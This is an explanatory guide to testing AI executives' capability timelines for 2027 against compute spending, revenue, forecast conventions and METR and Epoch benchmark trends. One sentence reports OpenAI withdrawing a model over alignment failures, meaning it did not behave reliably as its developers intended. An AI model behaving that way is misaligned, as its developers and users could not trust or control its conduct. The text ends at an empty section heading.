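# Judging whether AI capability gains will arrive on schedule in 2027, from executives' timelines and from investment

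## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence systems will reach a stated level of ability. Many of the best-known estimates come from the heads of the companies that build the systems. These companies also sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for the computers they will need, so an outsider can compare the executives' timelines with the companies' purchases.

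Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expects AI that surpasses top human experts in most fields and works on long tasks by itself. He calls this powerful AI, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was about 90 percent sure it would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly 50/50, that it would take one to three years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

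A company's spending does not follow simply from the date it gives for powerful AI. If its managers expected powerful AI within a year, and large revenue immediately afterwards, they would buy all the computing capacity they could get. If they privately expected it in ten years, they would buy about what their present customers need. If they did not know, they would buy an amount in between and look for contracts they could get out of. When Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy more, Amodei answered that a company that bought capacity for a particular date could go bankrupt if that date slipped by a year.

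The outsider, such as an investor, employer or civil servant, has to decide what to believe about the next twelve months. The public evidence in late 2026 is mixed. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, then brought its timeline forward by five months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). But the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply.

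The Business Times listed three possibilities: the insiders are badly wrong, they exaggerate for attention or funding, or they are right. These can overlap, since an executive may be right about the capability but a year early on the date, and may sound more confident in public because he has shares to sell. To sort this out, an outsider needs to define "on schedule" strictly, as the stated capability existing by the stated date, judged by criteria written down beforehand.

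### How the money moves

Customers pay an AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer pays the owners of large data centers, and the owners pay chipmakers.

The developer buys compute, the computing capacity it uses to train AI models, run research on them and serve them to customers. Compute consists of specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Only $2.38 billion of that went on serving customers, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute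 goes to R&D* (2026). Much of the work other than serving customers goes into later models.

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. Many of the owners are hyperscalers, companies with very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capex during 2026, and Amazon has since raised that figure. Anthropic's payments to Amazon for using the machines are a running cost.

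Much of the hyperscalers' capital spending goes to Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia had by then promised $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

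Every company in this chain has to order before it knows what its customers will want. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, and Anthropic has linked its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. So the capacity that comes into use in 2027 mostly reflects what buyers believed in 2025 and 2026.

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Some of what Anthropic pays Amazon may therefore be money that Amazon invested. When Amazon buys chips to fulfil its contract with Anthropic, the same machines count toward both Amazon's capex and Anthropic's obligations, so adding up the announcements along the chain counts some dollars twice.

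Those obligations are compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

Published totals for such commitments can differ because they count different things. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A month later MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives both figures and warns that they rest on different bases. A later version of the prospectus gave $900.9 billion for purchase commitments and leases together, about half of it due through 2030, according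 to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At least part of the rise across the three totals comes from one counting leases or upper limits that another leaves out, so the rise alone doesn't show that Anthropic's managers became much more confident within two months.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which multiplied by four gives a run-rate of about $46 billion. When a company is growing, its run-rate can be much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which makes a run-rate of about $67 billion. Its revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic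 Files Its S-1*. Both figures are correct, even though the run-rate is nearly double the twelve-month total. A company can also scale up a single month's revenue. Anthropic's July figure of more than $65 billion was current sales scaled up to a year, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who added that outsiders did not know how the company calculated it.

### Three dates

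An executive who says "we will have it in 2027" could mean the date when a capability first exists inside the company, when the public can use it, or when it earns large revenue, and these dates may be years apart.

Outsiders seldom learn when a model finished training. Anthropic opened its records to METR, which learned that three unreleased models had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR also judged that a public risk report from Anthropic had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

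The date a model becomes public depends on the company's decision to release it. *AI #188*, by thezvi, covers OpenAI's decision to withdraw what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had announced plans for. OpenAI withdrew it over alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. The model existed, but customers never got it. By early December OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market. Amodei has said that if a "country of geniuses" existed, everyone would know. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) suggests that a company might instead reach that level, hide the fact and keep the system to itself. An outsider could then score a correct forecast as a failure.

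Revenue comes later still, because it depends on diffusion, the spread of a working technology through the economy. Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the capability by one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. He expected a delay because a large company's lawyers have to approve a new tool, its security staff have to check it, and someone has to set it up for thousands of employees. Small startups adopt the same product many months sooner.

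Patel was not convinced. He said companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI that matched a good employee should be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. He thought people who blame diffusion are often making excuses for a model that cannot yet do the job.

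This disagreement determines how much weak revenue counts against a claim about capability. Patel's argument is strong for an AI that can replace a whole employee. It is weaker for one that does nine-tenths of a job, because the customer then has to reorganise the work around the missing part. Slow sales are therefore some evidence that the AI is less capable than described, but poor evidence about the month in which a narrower ability appeared.

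A forecast can succeed on one date and fail on another, as in this invented case. In January 2026 the head of an AI company says that by the end of 2027 its system will do the entire yearly audit of a mid-sized firm without human help. Relying on this forecast, she signs contracts for $40 billion of compute a year, starting in January 2028. A model inside the company does such an audit in October 2027, ahead of schedule. Safety testing lasts until April 2028, when customers first get access. Accounting firms then try it on old cases, and regulators take a year to decide whether to accept its audits. The product earns $8 billion in 2028, $20 billion in 2029 and $45 billion in 2030.

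Her forecast of the capability was right, but revenue over the first two years fell $52 billion short of the compute bill. A journalist going by the public release would call her four months late, while a shareholder waiting for sales to cover the contracts would call her two years late.

Anthropic is in the same position on a larger scale. Understanding AI pointed out that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Its contracts are therefore mainly a bet on the revenue date, and they are evidence about the internal date only indirectly, through the revenue date.

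### Three kinds of schedule

Some schedules come from extending a trend in past measurements. Two common measures are the 50% time horizon (the length of tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human) and the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI (a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks). Extending a trend does not require trusting insiders, but it misleads if the pace changes or if the tests become less like the work people care about. Naam raises the second problem, arguing that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

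An executive's stated date is a judgement. The executive may know of models that nobody outside the company has seen, but also gains if investors and recruits believe the date. Executives also tend to word these predictions loosely. Amodei described his date for powerful AI, 2026 or perhaps 2027, as a hunch that could be off by a year or two. Journalists can easily leave that margin out of a headline.

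Outside forecasters have also written dated scenarios, which describe the future as a sequence of events. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents speed up AI research itself in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Forecasters who write a scenario have to explain how one event leads to the next, and readers can check the intermediate events. But a scenario describes only one of many possible paths. A ten-step scenario in which each step has an 80 percent chance, once the previous ones have happened, has about an 11 percent chance of happening in full.

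Different kinds of schedules may rest on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group built its original forecasting model on METR's time-horizon measurements. When the group's date agrees with one extrapolated from METR's trend, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two dates came from independent data.

### Median and conditional forecasts

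A forecaster's median is the date by which she gives an event an even chance of having happened. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defined this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo thought the milestone was as likely to come after mid-2028 as before it, so "Kokotajlo predicts 2028" would be a poor summary of his forecast.

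Nor is the median the most likely year. Take an invented forecaster who spreads her probability like this:

| When the event happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

Her most likely single year is 2027 and her median is 2030, so she could write a scenario set in 2027 and tell an interviewer "2030" without contradicting herself. Similarly, *AI 2027* presented 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding while some of its authors held longer timelines, as the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg noted in *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. For a decision about 2027, the useful number is her 20 percent.

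"Median" can also refer to a panel's forecasts, where it means the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The answers on either side may differ widely, which the median doesn't show.

A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. Amodei gave one when he told Patel that AI would do end-to-end coding within one or two years, apart from an "irreducible uncertainty" that included turmoil at several companies or an invasion of Taiwan. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, an outsider has to estimate the probability of the condition. Suppose a capability has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if new data centers open on time and a 20 percent chance if they don't, and the data centers have a 70 percent chance of opening on time. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so anyone who quotes the 60 percent alone is assuming that the data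 centers will open on time.

### The order of work

The outsider should first rewrite the executive's statement as a checkable claim, with a test and a closing date, because the criteria are easy to change once the evidence is in. Measured trends then give a first estimate that doesn't depend on the executive, and independent forecasts show how other people interpret the same evidence. Next, the outsider should consider how accurate the executives' earlier dates were, what they know that outsiders do not, and what they stand to gain. The outsider can then examine investment, starting with the AI companies' compute contracts and moving on to hyperscaler spending and market prices. Possible delays need a separate check, because a model that is technically on track may still arrive late. The last step is to settle on a probability and note which events would change it.

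## Rewrite the executive's statement as a claim that can be checked

Most people see an AI executive's forecast in a headline, but the original statement is often weaker, so an outsider first needs to find the exact words. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. Because he gave no latest date, his statement would still be true if powerful AI arrived in 2045.

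The outsider takes the capability, the date and any probability from the executive's original words, and notes whether the statement is a forecast, a goal or a hunch, since each deserves different treatment. The outsider then decides who will judge the claim and on what evidence.

The capability needs the most careful definition. Amodei told Patel that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about programming, and he laid out a scale. At the bottom, AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code. Further up, it writes all of them, then does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent only at the top of the scale. A headline saying that AI will do 90 percent of programming could refer to lines of code or to tasks, and many readers will take it to mean jobs.

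Some statements name no capability. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported a prediction that AI capabilities would be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Nothing that happens by September 2027 could prove this wrong, because people differ in what scares them.

The period in a phrase such as "in two years" starts on the day the executive spoke, which may be long before the article appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quoted Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "in another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. The article is dated June 2026, but Fortune first ran a version of it in September 2025, so Altman's couple of years end around September 2027. A reader who counted from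 June 2026 would set the deadline nine months too late.

OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal. A company may set a goal it expects to miss, because an ambitious date makes staff work faster. If the company hasn't said how likely it thinks it is to succeed, an outsider should leave the probability blank rather than assume it is above 50 percent.

Other statements are conditional. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer." Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers add compute. If the laws stop holding, the outsider can't count the forecast as a miss. But someone could defend a failed forecast by citing the absence of powerful AI as proof that the laws stopped. To prevent this, the outsider has to write a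 separate test for the condition, such as a minimum yearly rise on a named benchmark.

The June condition also didn't cover delays that companies choose. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safety measures, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Under the strict definition of "on schedule," a system counts as late even if the company had a good reason to delay it.

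### Amodei's probabilities, and how they get lost

The odds Amodei gave Patel in February 2026 shifted as he spoke. For ten years, he said about 90 percent, also allowed 95 percent, and later said "99%, 95%." He also had a 50/50 hunch, first for one to two years and then for one to three.

Amodei gave no figure for the end of 2027, which comes about 1.9 years after the interview. The outsider can estimate one by spreading the 50 percent evenly over the two years from February 2027 to February 2029. About 0.9 years of that period fall before 2028, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 / 2, or about 22 percent. If the 50 percent belongs to the shorter range of one to two years, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.9, or about 45 percent. Both figures depend on the even spread, and Amodei might reject them. In the same interview he spoke of "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive within a few years. Still,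 a headline saying that he expects powerful AI by the end of 2027 implies a probability above 50 percent, which is more than his hunch supports on either reading.

Summaries tend to leave out the probability. In his description of the episode, Patel wrote that Amodei thought a country of geniuses was "just a few years away," without mentioning the even odds.

Anthropic has also stated its chief executive's claims more confidently than he did. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." On the web page announcing the submission, it wrote "we expect" instead of "could" and shortened the range to late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he had only called 2026 possible. Semafor then reported that Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers as early as next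 year," but Anthropic's date was for when the systems would emerge, which may be months before customers get one.

Journalists and compilers of predictions also change the capability that an executive predicted. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Amodei believes AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, and included no margin on the date. Lockwood, who keeps a list of AI leaders' predictions, recorded the 2024 statement as a forecast of superintelligence, but Amodei's definition of powerful AI does not use that word.

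A summary can also make a forecast sound more cautious than it was. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* said his 2024 essay suggested "we weren't anywhere near" such AI, although Amodei had said it could arrive in a year that was less than fifteen months away.

Short reports can keep at least part of the hedge. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported that it "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years." This omits the possibility of a much later date, but a reader can still see that he was giving an earliest date.

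### The statements still open in December 2026

The table lists statements that bear on 2027 and early 2028. Where the speaker gave an interval, the due date is the end of that interval, counted from the day the speaker made the statement.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | No latest date | Possibility |
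| Amodei, January 2025, in Lockwood's list | Repeats 2026–2027 | End of 2027 | Expectation, no probability |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | No latest date | Possibility |
| The same submission | Powerful AI will be built during the present US administration | January 2029 | Flat forecast |
| Anthropic's web page, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | March to June 2027 | Forecast, no probability |
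| Altman, September 2025, in Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI discoveries beyond unaided humans become very plausible | About September 2027 | Forecast of plausibility |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI could be as little as 1–2 years away | No latest date | Possibility |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | Country of geniuses in one to three years | February 2029 | Hunch, about 50/50 |
| The same interview | AI does software engineering from end to end in one or two years | February 2028 | Confident forecast, except for shocks such as war |
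| The same interview | A single model learns on the job within a year or two | February 2028 | "Good chance" |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold a year or two longer | June 2028 | Conditional forecast |
| OpenAI, reported by The Indian Express | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal |

Three of the twelve statements cannot be proven wrong, because they only say how soon something might happen. The first forecast that can be checked is the one on Anthropic's web page, which falls due in the first half of 2027. Altman calls a discovery "very plausible", which could be true even if nobody makes one, so the outsider should either ask him for an example that would count or leave the statement unscored.

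Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told an audience in June that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future," Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. That statement has no date, so it can't go in the table. Lockwood reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. Lockwood defines AGI as technology on a par with human abilities, a lower bar than Amodei's. If Hassabis meant the same thing by AGI, he expected an easier milestone than Amodei did, and expected it years later.

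### A worked example: powerful AI by 31 December 2027

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has six parts, and he reprinted it almost unchanged in January 2026. Anthropic's submission used a shorter, four-part version. It requires abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, while Amodei's definition requires a system smarter than they are. The shorter version also leaves out his requirement that the developer be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system could therefore meet Anthropic's version without meeting Amodei's.

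The following criteria use Amodei's version and combine its last two parts. The thresholds are one possible choice.

| Criterion | Test, with a deadline of 31 December 2027 | Where fair judges could differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | In biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, specialists compare the system's answers to ten new problems with a leading expert's, without knowing which is which. They prefer the system's on at least six problems in at least four fields. | Which fields are relevant, how many make "most," and who stands in for a laureate in fields without a Nobel Prize |
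| 2. Does any remote work better than the most capable humans | The system does 50 paid jobs that need a screen, keyboard, audio or video. Clients prefer its work to that of a top professional on at least 40. | Whether the system must beat the best person in the world or a very good one |
| 3. Works alone on tasks lasting weeks | The system takes on 20 projects that would each occupy a skilled person for two weeks. People only answer its questions. It completes at least 16. | What success rate counts as being able to do the work |
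| 4. Controls laboratory equipment and other physical tools | The system runs four unfamiliar experiments through existing machines and completes three. | Whether a technician may load samples or fix a jam |
| 5. Runs as millions of fast copies, alone or in teams | An auditor confirms from company records that the training compute could run two million copies at ten times human speed, and watches a large group finish a joint project. | Whether the copies must run or only be possible, and how to measure human speed |

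The first criterion is the vaguest. Mathematics, programming and engineering have no Nobel Prize, and a chemistry laureate may not be good at writing novels. Amodei's examples range from proving unsolved theorems, where mathematicians can check the proof, to writing extremely good novels, where good critics will disagree about the quality.

Suppose that in December 2027 a company has a system that beats the experts in mathematics, programming and engineering but not in biology or writing. It completes 14 of the 20 long projects and meets the other three criteria. One judge passes it because it beats the experts in most of the fields and completes most of the projects. Another fails it because she would not call someone who failed 30 percent of their assignments a genius. Both judges can defend their reading from Amodei's essay. The system fails under the written thresholds, which require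 four fields and 16 projects. If that seems too harsh, it is better to lower the thresholds now, while nobody knows whom the change would help.

The outsider also has to name the judges, for example three people who neither work for an AI developer nor own shares in one, and who decide by majority. The judges could use published tests by independent evaluators, and company records that an evaluator has inspected. They should accept evidence until 31 March 2028, as long as it concerns a system that existed by the deadline. Without that grace period, a model that a company finished in December and tested in January would count as late. If there is no good evidence by the end of March, the judges record "not shown," and anyone who had to act on the claim treats it as not met.

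They should also score each criterion separately. An employer deciding whether to hand over month-end accounting to AI cares mostly about the second and third criteria and can ignore the laboratory one.

Amodei told Patel that everyone would know if a country of geniuses existed, which suggests a simpler test. It needs no panel and works well for ruling out a false claim. It would work less well for dating the gradual arrival he predicts. In the same interview he described progress as "soft, smooth exponentials." If each model is somewhat better than the last, people may agree by 2029 that powerful AI exists and still argue about the year it appeared.

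Patel gave a better test for one part of the definition. He asked when he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei accepted the example and guessed it would take one to three years. A producer could run this test by comparing unlabelled edits, but the six-month trial would have to start by the end of June 2027 to finish before the deadline.

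### When the date keeps moving

An executive who says "two to three years away" every year has a rolling horizon, so the predicted date is never reached. To detect one, the outsider collects the speaker's statements about the same capability, converts each one to a calendar date, and divides how far the predicted date moved by the time between the statements. Suppose an executive says "in two years" in January 2025 and again in January 2027. The predicted date has moved from January 2027 to January 2029, which is 24 months in 24 months, so the ratio is 1. If the second statement is "this month" instead, the date has not moved and the ratio is 0.

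The two statements must give the same kind of date. If the first gives an earliest possible date and the second gives a median estimate, the comparison will show a delay even if the speaker's views have not changed.

A forecaster's median date can move later even if she made no mistake. The invented forecaster in the previous section gave an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and had a median of 2030. If 2027 passes without the event and she learns nothing else, she has to divide each of her remaining probabilities by 0.8. The total through 2030 is then 35/80, or about 44 percent, so her median has moved past 2030. A long run of failures is harder to excuse. If someone gives an event even odds of happening within two years, repeats the forecast every two years, and is right about the odds each time, the chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 32.

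Amodei's essays of October 2024 and January 2026 are the fairest to compare, because both give an earliest date and use the same definition. In the first he wrote "as early as 2026." In the second, 15 months later, he wrote "as little as 1–2 years," which means January 2027 at the earliest. If he first meant January 2026, the date moved by 12 months in 15, a ratio of 0.8, which is close to a rolling horizon. If he meant November 2026, in line with Anthropic's "late 2026," the date moved by two months, a ratio of about 0.13.

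A critic could also point out that Amodei introduced the interval of one to two years in January 2026 with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*," but the forecast in that essay gives a year and no interval. Counted from the essay's publication in October 2024, the interval would have ended in October 2026. By restating the forecast as an interval in January 2026, he moved its latest date to January 2028. A month later he told Patel "maybe more like one to three," which moved the latest date to February 2029.

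In Amodei's defense, the second half of 2027 fits all of his own statements about powerful AI in the table, and is within the year or two of margin he allowed on his original hunch. There is also weak evidence that his expectations may have moved earlier over a longer period. In 2007 he told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI exceeds the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which relied on New York Times reporting. The evidence is weak because "by 2040" sets only an outer limit and the Singularity is not the same as powerful AI.

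The predicted date has so far slipped by between two months and a year, which is too little to establish a rolling horizon. A deliberate slowdown would make later statements harder to interpret. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei, who argued in September for slowing development to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. If he gives a later date in 2027, the outsider would need to ask how much of the change comes from any slowdown.

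If Amodei's date is fixed, the interval he states should shrink to months by the middle of 2027, unless there is such a slowdown. If he says in June 2027 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, his earliest date will have moved 17 months in 17 months, from January 2027 to June 2028. His forecast will then no longer include the second half of 2027.

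## Project the measured trends to the end of 2027

After writing down what would count as success, the outsider can estimate how capable AI systems will be at the end of 2027 if they keep improving at the pace of recent years. The estimate requires a measure, a starting value and a growth rate. METR's 50% time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index both go back far enough to estimate a growth rate.

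### How METR measures the length of a task

Most AI tests stop being useful within a few years because models learn to answer nearly every question. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR's original study avoided this problem. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours. It then rated every task by how long a human expert needed, which let it plot weak models from 2019 and much stronger ones from 2025 on one chart.

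METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The hours are human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time. It will also fail about half the tasks of that length, and the user has to find out which half.

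The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file as it stood in early October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
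| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%. If those estimates are right, the newer model sometimes managed much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it.

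Both horizons are measured on tasks with clear instructions and a definite standard of success, so they leave out much of what people do at work. An engineer, for example, may first have to find out what the customer wants, and a manager may disagree with her about whether the finished product is good.

### From 16 hours to the end of 2027

In March 2026 METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every d months from 16 hours, it will reach 16 × 2^(21/d) hours by the end of December 2027, 21 months later.

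| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 months | 50% horizon, end of 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | about 130 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 5.25 | about 600 hours | 15 |
| 89 days | 7.2 | about 2,300 hours | 58 |

The three doubling times come from different periods in METR's data. Seven months was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, and 89 days is its January 2026 fit to models released since 2024. Four months lies between two other estimates. METR (2026) found 131 days for models since 2023, while *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same data, put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

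METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a person longer than that, so a strong model fails only a handful, and one lucky or unlucky result can move its estimate by many hours. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, where the top of the confidence interval is more than 11 times the bottom. That gap equals 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

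The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. A time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 235 hours by the end of 2027 at the old rate, or about 470 at the new one.

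The 80% horizon can move even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the old tasks. In the later data it was 49 minutes, though the model's 50% horizon hardly changed.

The 16-hour starting value may be far too low. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in Mythos Preview's capability index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon since Opus 4.6, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or 87 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 87 hours leads to about 3,300 hours instead of 600. The conversion assumes that the old relation between the index and the horizon still held for a model too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Still, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take more than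 40 hours, so 16 hours is probably an underestimate for work of that kind.

METR published further evaluations of public models on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The projections above start from the March value, and anyone repeating them should use METR's newest figure. An outsider should also avoid using "600 hours on METR's test" as a criterion for December 2027, unless METR has by then collected enough tasks of that length to measure it.

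### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids some of this trouble by using many benchmarks together. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score and fits a curve for each benchmark, which links the capability score to the expected result. In simplified form, the expected share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability score, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of its curve. Models that have taken both an old test and a harder new one connect the two, so the scale can continue after the old test wears out. Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

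The top score rises roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace rose by 90 percent in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models and to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

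In September 2026 the top score was 167. Adding 15 points a year for a year and four months gives 187 at the end of 2027, and adding 14 points a year gives 186.

Two invented benchmarks, whose curves both have a steepness of 0.1, illustrate what a twenty-point gain means. On one with a difficulty of 160, a rise in a model's score from 167 to 187 lifts its share of correct answers from 67 to 94 percent. On a harder one with a difficulty of 190, the same rise lifts the share from 9 to 43 percent. After another year on trend, models would thus get nearly all the answers right on many of today's tests and do much better on some that now look almost impossible.

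Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data as a chart. That is 7 points above September's best score, whereas the trend would have added about 3 points in those two months. Starting from 174 and adding the same 15 points a year would raise the projection for the end of 2027 to about 191.

Whether the public frontier has sped up at all also depends on that one score. From GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, the top score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the old trend. Including November raises the rate to about 19 points a year. Globaia warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates the index, so part of the jump may come from recalculation. The next few models will show whether the rest was a one-off.

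The index covers only skills that have benchmarks, and no score marks the point at which a model can do a particular job. A company could also train its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would raise their scores more than their usefulness.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

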